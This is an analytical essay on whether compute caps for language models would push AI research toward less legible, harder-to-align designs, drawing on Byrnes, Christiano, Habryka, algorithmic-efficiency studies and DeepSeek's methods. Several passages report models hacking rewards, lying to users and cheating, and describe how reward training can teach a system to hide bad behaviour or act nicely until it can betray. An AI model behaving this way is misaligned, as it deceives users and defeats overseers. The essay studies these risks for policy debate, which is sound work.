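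Byrnes guesses that someone could train such a system from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics chip, with a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022. Once the approach did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. Tens of thousands of groups could then build it.

The brain is good evidence that such an algorithm exists, but little evidence of when anyone will find it. Byrnes thinks it will probably take 5 to 25 years, but doesn't put much weight on that range. Byrnes also expects language models to be no more than useful tools for finding it, like search engines or programming libraries. That expectation looks weaker than it did in 2025, because AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The essay had used the hypothesis, then still open, as an example of a hard problem that might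 have an elegant solution. If AI can also help researchers find a new paradigm, a cap that holds back language models would delay that discovery too.

Byrnes's argument about alignment starts from how a system gets its abilities. Pretraining turns what a language model observes directly into what it does. If the next word in a training text is "cat", the model becomes more likely to write "cat" in the same situation. People, by contrast, imitate others only when they want to, so someone who watches a person they despise go skateboarding may become less likely to try it.

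So when a language model does something clever, Byrnes thinks the explanation is 99% that a human would have written the same thing. A made-up example in *Foom & Doom 2* gives the chance that a model writes a correct proof of a difficult theorem at each stage:

- Before any training: 10⁻⁵⁰
- After pretraining: 0.1%
- After training on human or AI feedback: 1%
- After reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers: 30%

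Pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. Byrnes thinks the later stages of training mostly select among patterns of behaviour the model learned from human writing. Since people who behave kindly in text aren't usually plotting to betray someone, a model that imitates them probably isn't either.

A brain-like system would have no such head start. It might see a man waiting in a queue and learn that queues lead to ice cream, but this wouldn't make it want to queue or care about the man. Its desires would come from its reward function, the code that defines what counts as success. Byrnes expects the system to pursue what the code rewards, which may not be what its programmers meant, and thinks nobody yet knows what code to write. For instance, a reward for behaviour that looks good can just as easily teach the system to hide bad behaviour as to avoid it.

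Such a system would also keep learning while in use, so its motives could change after the last safety test. A weaker AI would struggle to supervise it by checking a sample of its decisions. If the system had spent six months building up a company, each decision would depend on what it had learned in that time, and the supervisor would have to learn it too.

Most of the argument that language models are easier to align is about motives. A brain-like system would probably also be less legible, since its plans would be in a learned model of the world and wouldn't have to pass through text. But Byrnes hopes that programmers will one day be able to write its reward function as a short piece of readable code, which nobody can do for a language model. That part of a brain-like system might then be easier to understand.

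In a comment on the essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that the break would be less sharp. Greenblatt expects many or most safety techniques to transfer between systems like MuZero and language models, including training on human feedback, interpretability, and AI control, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned. Greenblatt also expects that if MuZero-like methods return, developers will probably use language models as a component, and weak versions will appear before strong ones. Byrnes replies that human feedback works on language models only because developers apply it lightly. When they apply it heavily, the model starts to write nonsense that happens to score well. A brain-like system would have to learn everything from its reward, so light training wouldn't be enough to make it capable.

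If Byrnes is right about the compute, a pause couldn't directly restrict brain-like AI and might even help the people trying to build it. Byrnes thinks progress depends mainly on researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results. When campaigners criticise language models, these researchers can present themselves as allies, and many already describe their work with words like "controllability" and "interpretability". Byrnes considers them sincere but mistaken. A pause could backfire this way even if no money or chips moved. However, Byrnes gives only examples of the branding, and no evidence that it has attracted funding or talent.

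Byrnes thinks that if language models can become AGI at all, it will probably be because developers have removed whatever makes today's models fairly safe, so he doesn't think the world should stick with language models.

### Reinforcement learning within language models

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a similar objection when Christiano's post appeared. He thought Christiano had described only one way of building language model agents, and not the most likely one. He expected that developers would probably train models end to end on complicated tasks, and that the models would learn to do more of their planning internally. He considered this among the worst ways for AI to develop. In this scenario, language models would become harder to read even without a pause in scaling.

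Habryka also doubted that splitting a task into readable parts helped much, since AutoGPT didn't really work. Another commenter offered a counterexample in Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft by writing code and got worse when its developers removed parts of the scaffolding. Habryka accepted the example, but suspected that people outside the big labs used scaffolding because they couldn't retrain the model, whereas OpenAI would "probably just reinforcement learn a bunch".

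In reply, Christiano predicted that the gap between a model's instant answers and what it could do with written reasoning and tools would keep growing. He expected end-to-end training to make only a marginal difference to performance, and he thought models trained that way would still use steps that at least looked comprehensible to people. Habryka expected end-to-end training to make a big difference, written reasoning to become less faithful, and some internal equivalent of that reasoning to take over.

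Christiano also described a possible compromise, process-based reinforcement learning. An overseer rates each action, perhaps after reading the model's reasons for it, and the reward doesn't depend on what happens when the model carries it out. This reduces the incentive to cheat to get good results. Christiano thought this approach would be more competitive than pure imitation, but saw a good chance that it still wouldn't be competitive enough, in which case developers might have to reward some outcomes.

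Byrnes argues that rewarding outcomes could make a language model less trustworthy. In this account, some of a model's behaviour after pretraining is reliably nice, some is nice only until there is an opportunity for betrayal, and a lot is incoherent or rude. Training on human feedback removes most of the incoherent and rude behaviour, but it can't separate the two kinds of niceness because they look the same to the person giving the feedback. Training on outcomes then rewards whatever succeeds, including lying and cheating, so the share of treacherous behaviour grows. Byrnes bases this partly on theory and partly on users' reports that reasoning models cheat more than earlier ones. The proportions of each kind of behaviour are guesses, and better training tasks might keep the treacherous share small.

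### Whether people can inspect any neural network

Some opponents of a pause make a more optimistic argument that would also apply to most of the alternatives. They call neural networks "white boxes" because developers can read and change every number inside them, which nobody can do with a human brain. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how each number affects the model's score and adjusts them all slightly to improve it. They argue that this process would act on even a secret plan to harm people, and would tend to remove it because the plan does nothing to improve the score. They compare this to the brain, where simple reward circuits reliably produce empathy and parental instincts even though evolution could specify those circuits only crudely.

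This argument doesn't depend on language, so it applies equally to a network that reasons in vectors or one that learns to play games. Anyone who accepts it should therefore not be very worried about the second premise. Its advocates oppose a pause for other reasons, such as the harm to safety research. Opponents who cite both the white-box argument and the loss of legible AI against a pause need to explain why that loss would matter much.

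Researchers can see every number in a language model without knowing what the numbers mean, so the white-box argument is stronger on training than on legibility. Even on training the argument has a gap, because gradient descent acts only on what affects the score. If a plan to misbehave later has no effect on behaviour during training, only a general bias towards simpler solutions would remove it. Supporters of the argument think this bias is strong, which is incompatible with Byrnes's view that training on feedback can't distinguish lasting niceness from temporary niceness.

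The argument gives some reason to hope that researchers could develop tools for interpreting unfamiliar designs. At least one researcher who studies recurrent networks, which carry information forward in vectors without writing it down, finds them easier to interpret than ordinary language models, but admits to being biased and says few others in AI safety work on them.

The opposite view is that current models have little legibility to lose. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call these models' inner workings "effectively opaque" and say that nobody can be certain why an AI made a given choice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt superintelligence development. They agree with Byrnes that other paradigms would probably need much less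 compute, which is one reason their draft treaty restricts research as well as training.

Language models' internals are harder to read than their written reasoning, which has already helped overseers catch models cheating. How much legibility matters in this debate therefore depends mostly on how far the written reasoning can be trusted. People who think it is worth very little, including some who favour a halt, have no reason to oppose a halt on the grounds that language models are easier to align.

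### What has changed since 2023

In the 2023 picture, people built agents around a finished language model. Developers had trained the model to predict text and please human raters, but not on whether those agents succeeded. Leading developers now train models to act as agents. They give a model a long task, such as repairing software, and reward it if the result passes a test. The model makes its own plan, decides when to use tools and may hand parts of the work to copies of itself. Developers still use scaffolding, but it no longer supplies most of the planning.

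Habryka was right that this training would make a big difference. Christiano was right that written reasoning and tools would become more important. His prediction that trained agents would keep using steps people can follow has also held so far, at least on the surface, but how long that will last is uncertain.

The claim that agents would have no score to exploit has held up worst. Christiano thought language agents might reach human-level usefulness before anyone saw serious reward hacking, in which a model gets reward in ways its developers didn't intend. Scher and colleagues report that current models, especially reasoning models, hack rewards and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. According to Byrnes, OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted to using training tasks that models could pass by cheating.

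Some of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's reassurances have also become weaker. They argued that the language model inside an agent would have no incentive to mislead anyone, partly because nobody would tell it that its answers controlled an agent. That reason doesn't apply to a model that has spent much of its training acting as an agent. They also pointed out that the model's parameters don't change while the agent is working, so it could pursue a long-term plan only by leaving notes in files that people can read. This is still mostly true, but it would stop being true if developers adopted the continual learning that Byrnes expects.

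So the case for language models has become narrower. They still learn most of what they know from human writing, reason largely in text and use tools that people designed. But they are now also trained with reinforcement learning, and how much a language agent differs from the systems that people feared in 2023 now depends partly on how much it was trained on results.

A compute limit could change that proportion without anyone inventing a new paradigm. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining and 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning, or 9% of the total. If a rule froze only pretraining and reinforcement learning grew 4x a year, its share would reach about 62% after two years. Byrnes notes that most of this compute goes into generating attempts and relatively little into changing the model, so the share overstates reinforcement learning's influence on behaviour. Still, a shift in this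 direction is what worries Byrnes and Habryka. If a rule counted all training compute, developers would have to divide one allowance between the two stages. They would then have more reason to seek gains from longer written reasoning and better scaffolding, as Christiano hoped.

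## How much past progress came from algorithms, and how much compute they needed

No leading developer has worked for long under a cap on training run size, so the evidence on how much algorithms would improve under one is indirect. Researchers have measured how fast algorithms improved while compute was plentiful, and how much compute particular improvements took to develop. These measurements seem to conflict, mainly because a method can take little compute to discover but need enormous training runs to be of much use.

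### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition over seven years, or about 1.7x a year. For language models, Ho and colleagues analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, judging each model by how well it predicted standard texts, and found a gain of about 3x a year. They also found that growth in compute contributed more to progress over that period than better algorithms did.

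Ho and colleagues returned to the question in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Models master most benchmarks within a few years or even months, so no single test covers a long period. The paper therefore puts models and benchmarks on one numerical scale, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same test. According to Epoch AI's article of the same name, the researchers then used data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement in these scores came from more compute, and attributed the rest to better software. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

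*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a much higher gain of 16x to 60x a year. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the draft treaty on superintelligence was written. The post covers 2023 to 2025, includes post-training (the stages after pretraining), and considers only models that reached some level of capability with less compute than any earlier model. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Many people think their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes later models look very efficient by comparison. Without those two models, Shah would expect a figure similar to earlier estimates.

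The last column of this table shows how long a tenfold saving in compute would take at each rate. If algorithms kept improving as before, a rule that allowed only a tenth of the compute used for today's best model would delay that model's capabilities by about that long.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Time to a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | 4.3 years |
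| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3x | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks combined | 6x | 1.3 years |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16–60x | 7–10 months |

All of these figures are residuals, meaning they include everything apart from compute that improved results, such as cleaner data and training on a stronger model's answers. A cap would probably make that last technique less effective. A small developer that trains on a larger company's model benefits from that company's compute, and if a cap stopped the largest models from growing, there would eventually be less to copy.

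The estimates also differ on whether algorithms or compute contributed more. If training compute grows 4x a year, as in the earlier worked example, algorithmic progress of 3x a year accounts for 44% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, and progress of 6x a year accounts for 56%.

### Frontier models under 10²⁶ FLOP

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who has better data on this than outsiders do, writes in a post that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports a stronger claim from the same post, that as AI makes research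 more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even with no limit on how fast it does research.

Anthropic may not be typical of AI developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledges that it can't see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

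"Most" leaves room for exceptions, which could include the strongest models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. In the discussion under it, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the smaller Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below the line, while the larger Fable and Mythos models may have been above it, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Nesov uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP as an illustrative figure for Fable 5. These are an outsider's guesses, and Nesov has just had to revise earlier ones downward.

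A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per training run would therefore have allowed most of the year's Claude models, though perhaps not the best. A cap of 10²⁵ would probably have blocked several, and a cap of 10²⁴ would probably have blocked them all. McCandlish expects that lowering the regulatory threshold to 10²⁵ would cover more Claude models, but Anthropic hasn't published compute figures for each model.

The next table shows how long each cap would have delayed a model if algorithms had kept improving 6x a year.

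| Run cap | Model that took just under 10²⁶ FLOP | Model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | No delay | 0.6 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.6 years | 3.2 years |

Even the shortest of these delays may be an overestimate. Nesov thinks that methods that became available in 2026, after Fable 5's pretraining, could cut the compute needed by a factor of about three. If so, a developer could already build a model as good as Fable 5 within a cap of 10²⁶.

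AI companies still need a lot of compute. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers use large amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. The Anthropic figures suggest that a cap on individual training runs near the current frontier would restrict little, but they don't suggest this about a cap on total compute.

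### How much compute it took to develop new methods

Barnett tried to measure how much compute researchers need for algorithmic innovations. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These were two of the best open models of their time, and their developers had described their methods in detail. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train all the models in the original paper. Where possible, he also recorded hardware capacity, the number of operations per second that the researchers' chips could perform.

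The total compute used to develop an innovation is often tiny. All the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer ran on one machine with eight chips and took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of 10²⁶. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training whole models.

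Barnett concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Limiting them to eight H100s, Nvidia chips that leading companies use by the tens of thousands, would also have ruled out only about half.

That share is an average over ten years, though, and research has become more expensive. Counting the entries in Barnett's list separately for 2024 gives a different picture:

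| Limit on a project's total compute | All 36 innovations | The 8 from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 18 possible | 0 possible |
| 10²² FLOP | 24 possible | 1 possible |
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 possible | 3 possible |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 36 possible | 8 possible |

So a limit that allows half of all the innovations would still rule out all the recent ones. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, compute per innovation grew about 2.5x a year. If that continues, Barnett expects median compute to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and the median hardware to be about 1,000 H100s.

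A limit of 10²⁴ would still have allowed everything on the list, and it is a hundred times lower than the figure Kaplan gives for Claude. Barnett's limits are also stricter than a cap on each training run, because they cover all the compute a researcher or company uses over some period, and most of the papers report many runs, each smaller than the total. A cap of 10²⁵ per run would not have prevented any of the published experiments.

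Limits on hardware would have stopped different research than limits on operations. Some of the innovations that took almost no compute are ways of dividing a model among many chips, so researchers needed many chips to test them. Testing one from 2021 took hardware with about the capacity of 480 H100s, but hardly any operations. A limit of eight chips would have prevented researchers from testing it the same way, even though a limit on operations would not have affected it.

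The study's main weakness is that it relies on papers, which usually leave out failed experiments. Some also leave out the larger tests that persuade a company to adopt a method. If this unreported work took 100 times as much compute as the published experiments, a budget of 10²³ FLOP would have allowed only half the innovations, and none from 2024. On the other hand, researchers short of compute would probably have found ways to use less. Barnett also had to leave out the unpublished methods of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything that happens after pretraining.

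### Cheap to discover, valuable at scale

Counting innovations gives each one the same weight. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much each one contributed. Their result is less encouraging for anyone hoping to make progress with small training runs.

They began with an estimate, based on earlier work by Ho and colleagues, that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the most important innovations of the period, and found that these accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another 10-fold, so the total was below 100-fold. They then compared transformers with their predecessors, recurrent networks called LSTMs, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew as the models got larger. By extrapolating that trend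 to the largest models of 2023, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a summary that draws on the paper, highlights the switch to the transformer and a correction known as Chinchilla scaling. Developers had been using a mistaken rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text, which DeepMind researchers corrected in 2022. Both changes matter most in large runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly puts the transformer's gain at 10x to 50x at large scale, and reports that methods of this kind did little for small models or even made them worse.

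A 22,000x gain over 11 years is about 2.5x a year, while a 100x gain is about 1.5x. Someone training small models over those years would have seen less than 1.5x a year. At 1.5x a year, a 1,000-fold gain would take about 17 years, compared with less than eight at 2.5x.

Barnett's study and this one are compatible, because Barnett estimates how much compute it takes to discover a method, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate how large a training run has to be before the method helps. The transformer took little compute to discover but helps most at large scale. Under a permanent limit at GPT-2's level, researchers could still have invented it, but they would have missed most of its benefits and might not have realised how good it was. Chinchilla scaling took a lot of compute to discover, about 10²³ FLOP of experiments, and it also needs large training runs to be of much use.

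A cap near today's frontier, by contrast, would let developers keep the full benefit that transformers bring at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. They would lose only future methods whose benefits appear only above the cap, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

Davidson expects scale-dependent innovation to have a fairly small effect over short periods, and explains why with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company can test the new algorithms with the 10²⁵ FLOP it used in 2025. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the new ones are 2.5 times as efficient at that scale.

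With these numbers, a 1,000-fold gain would take 7.5 years if compute were frozen, instead of 5.7. Freezing compute slows progress much less here than in the historical data because the company in Davidson's example compares algorithms after one year, when compute has only tripled. From 2012 to 2023, the largest runs grew by many orders of magnitude, and one design change accounted for most of the gain. The historical data are the better guide if future progress depends on finding another design like the transformer, and Davidson's example is if progress consists of steady refinements. AI companies could settle much of this question by publishing how their newest algorithms perform in smaller runs.

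### Whether more research labour can replace experiments

A cap on total compute would directly limit experiments, so companies would have to rely more on researchers and AI assistants. Both need chips to test their ideas, but it's unclear how much they could do with fewer. Whitfill and Wu calculated in two ways whether extra labour could make up for the lost compute, and got opposite answers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a middle assumption, which comes from Ryan Greenblatt:

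software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this formula, more of either input always helps, but with diminishing returns. If research compute is fixed, ten times as much labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. If a cap halves research compute, labour has to rise by about 76% to keep progress at the same pace, and if compute falls to a tenth, labour has to rise 6.6-fold. Hiring that many good researchers would be nearly impossible. AI might be able to supply the equivalent labour, although it also needs chips to run on.

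Anthropic is the best-studied recent case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speedup.

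There are reasons to be careful about treating that as evidence that labour can drive progress without larger runs. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis. METR discloses in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. Allowing for the extra chips brings AI's share of the speedup below half and, in Tadepalli's view, strengthens the case for rules that restrict research compute.

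Another possible explanation is a change in training method. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, before coding agents were good enough to be responsible. That was when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic may have made the same change a year later. If so, part of the speedup would come from the new method and wouldn't show that AI labour can stand in for compute.

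None of these explanations depends on larger training runs, so progress of this kind could probably continue under a cap on run size. The Anthropic case is much weaker evidence about the effects of a cap on total compute, because research compute was growing the whole time.

### Reinforcement learning as a substitute

Reinforcement learning is an obvious alternative for developers who can't scale up pretraining, but OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning models suggest that it takes a lot of compute.

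When OpenAI announced the first of these models, o1, in 2024, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. One showed the effect of more reinforcement learning and the other the effect of longer reasoning. The horizontal axes had no numbers, but each covered about a 100-fold range of compute. With 100 times as much reasoning, the score rose from roughly 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%, and at that rate it would take a 10,000-fold increase to go from 20% to 80%. A later chart for o3, the next model in the series, fits this fairly well, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold.

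Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold helps about as much as tripling the amount of reasoning. Other estimates suggest that increasing training compute 100-fold, at a time when nearly all of it was pretraining, helped about as much as increasing reasoning 1,000-fold. Together, these estimates imply that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning helps only about as much as doubling pretraining.

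Scaling up reinforcement learning was worthwhile at first because it added little to total training compute. If a company uses 1% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total by only 9%. But a chart that xAI published in July 2025 suggested that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for Grok 4. From there, another tenfold increase would multiply total training compute by 5.5.

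A cap on pretraining compute alone would then push developers much harder towards reinforcement learning than a cap on all training compute. Suppose a developer under a cap on all training compute splits its allowance equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, then raises the share for reinforcement learning to 90%. Reinforcement learning compute grows 1.8x, which is worth about 22% more pretraining, but pretraining compute falls by a factor of five, so the developer loses far more than it gains. If the cap counts only pretraining, the developer can add reinforcement learning without giving up any pretraining, and growing reinforcement learning 4x a year would be worth about as much as growing pretraining 1.6x a year.

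These conversion rates come from a handful of charts and mostly one kind of test, so they could easily be wrong by a large factor. They also assume that reinforcement learning methods stay the same. On broader measures, the gains have been large. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining performance but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, while GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining, scored 137. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (Epoch AI) finds that the best score on Epoch's own index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared.

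Most of those gains came while reinforcement learning still used little compute, so they don't show that developers could repeat them under a cap. Developers also didn't have to rely on reinforcement learning alone. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that since late 2025, when it was reasonable to think that pretraining had stalled, OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text about seven times faster than they did from 2022 to 2025. Under a cap on all training compute, developers might well do better to look for compute savings in pretraining.

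Most of the early gains from reinforcement learning came from teaching models to make good use of much longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one comparison. The longer chains take more compute every time someone uses the model, so a cap on total compute would restrict them. But the extra reasoning is text, at least at first, so this substitute is more legible than the term "reinforcement learning" might suggest.

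### Whether more efficient has meant less legible

Barnett's list also provides a rough test of the second premise. If making models more efficient tends to make them less legible, many of the 36 innovations should have had that effect. Barnett didn't classify the innovations by legibility, so the sorting below is an interpretation based on how each method works, and some entries are debatable.

| Likely effect on legibility | Number | Examples |
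|---|---|---|
| None, because the model does the same mathematics faster | 13 | FlashAttention, ways of dividing a model among chips |
| Little or none, because reasoning still passes through text in the same way | 19 | Cleaner data, lower-precision arithmetic, Chinchilla scaling |
| Probably more legible | 2 | The transformer, DeepSeek's mixture of experts |
| Possibly less legible | 2 | Two versions of multi-token prediction |

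The transformer contributed more to efficiency than any other change, and it also made long hidden reasoning harder. An LSTM passes a vector from each word to the next, so its opaque serial depth grows with the length of the text. In a transformer, long reasoning has to go through written tokens. That second effect was luck, since the transformer's inventors mainly wanted a network that could process all the words of a text at once. DeepSeek's mixture of experts is in the same row because Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that such models probably have less opaque depth than ordinary ones.

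Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens at once, not just the next one. This might lead it to plan more of its answer before writing, though that is a guess. The two versions on the list needed more compute than any other innovation there, about 1.7 × 10²³ and 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so a tightening limit on research compute would have ruled them out first.

By this classification, 32 of the 36 innovations made little or no difference to legibility, which is fairly good evidence against a general trade-off between efficiency and legibility. It is much weaker evidence about what researchers would try under a cap. Barnett included only methods used in two language models that reason in text, so the list could not include designs that reason without it. The list also excludes reinforcement learning, where many of the concerns about readable reasoning arise.

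Latent reasoning is the obvious counterexample, since it saves reasoning steps by replacing words with vectors. The GPT-2 experiment showed this with only a small, old model, so even a very strict cap would probably have allowed it.

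## What happened when a key resource was limited: Chinese AI labs and arms treaties

Chinese AI companies have come closer than anyone else to working under a compute limit. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese developers have competed with American companies that could buy far more computing power. If the first two premises hold, the Chinese companies should have put more effort into algorithms, and their models should have become harder to read. DeepSeek is the best test case because it publishes its methods in unusual detail.

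### Training under the chip controls

The 2022 rules covered chips that combined fast calculation with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for the Chinese market with slower links, and sold it there legally until the United States banned it too in October 2023. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025), gives the H800's link speed as 400 gigabytes per second, down from 900. DeepSeek used 2,048 of these chips to train V3, the language model it released in December 2024. Its network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but the company deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

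DeepSeek trained V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of 10²⁶. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The famous $5.6 million figure leaves out all the earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek reports that V3 beat the other open models of its time and performed about as well as leading closed models such as GPT-4o.

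### What the efficiency methods do

V3 is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus one that handles every token. Each of these layers scores the 256 experts for each token, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their results. Only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters are used for each token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. The experts run in parallel, so adding more doesn't lengthen the chain of hidden steps or make the model less legible.

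V3's compressed attention mainly saves memory. When a transformer generates a token, it draws on the earlier ones. For each earlier token, it stores a "key", used to calculate how relevant that token is, and a "value", which holds the information to pass on, so memory use grows with the length of the text. V3 compresses each token's keys and values into one much shorter vector, which it stores and expands when needed. This takes about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52.

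DeepSeek calls this method "multi-head latent attention", but it isn't latent reasoning, because long reasoning still has to go through written tokens. If anything, the method encourages readable reasoning, because it lets models produce long chains of thought with fewer computing resources.

Low-precision training stores many of the numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory they need and speeds up the arithmetic. Rounding errors can build up, so DeepSeek gives each small block of numbers its own scale and adds up the results at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, this method changed accuracy by less than 0.25%. Low-precision training should not affect legibility, since the model does the same calculations with slightly less precise numbers.

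DeepSeek's fourth saving is in reinforcement learning. The standard method, PPO, trains a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. This network is usually about as large as the model itself. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, does without it. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the method scores each one against the rest of the group:

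advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and four are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts are correct or all 16 are wrong, the problem provides no training signal.

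Dropping the value model has no direct effect on legibility, because a value model only predicts rewards and doesn't check whether anyone can follow the reasoning. The indirect effects could matter more, since a developer can do more reinforcement learning when it takes less compute. DeepSeek also decided not to use neural networks to grade the answers or the steps in reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives two reasons: models learn to exploit such graders, and retraining the graders takes substantial compute. The second reason links scarce compute to less oversight of the reasoning process, though DeepSeek might have made the same choice for the first reason alone.

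### How much of this was a response to scarcity

The chip controls clearly shaped some of DeepSeek's engineering. The best example is how its V3 model chooses experts. DeepSeek's chips sit in groups of eight. The controls slowed the links within each group, but these were still about four times as fast as the links between groups. DeepSeek spread the experts over eight groups and let each token go to experts in at most four of them, which halved the worst-case traffic on the slower links. DeepSeek adopted this restriction on the model's design because of the hardware it could get.

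The broader ideas predate the controls. Google researchers had published work on mixture-of-experts language models by 2017, and American companies with plenty of chips use them too. Nvidia already supported 8-bit training, although DeepSeek was the first to use it for a large open model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that technical commentators attributed the low cost of DeepSeek's next model, R1, partly to engineering ingenuity under the controls, but also to its architecture and heavy use of reinforcement learning.

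DeepSeek later removed the four-group rule from its V4 models. So the design choice that the controls most clearly caused was minor, short-lived and unrelated to legibility. This is reasonable evidence for the first premise, since scarcity did redirect effort. But DeepSeek directed that effort at making a familiar kind of model cheaper and stayed within the existing paradigm.

### R1-Zero and the return to readable reasoning

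DeepSeek's work on reinforcement learning is better evidence for the second premise. In January 2025 the company described R1-Zero, an experiment in training a model to reason without showing it examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek started with the pretrained V3 model and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic that a program could check. It instructed the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for using the markers properly, regardless of the content of its reasoning.

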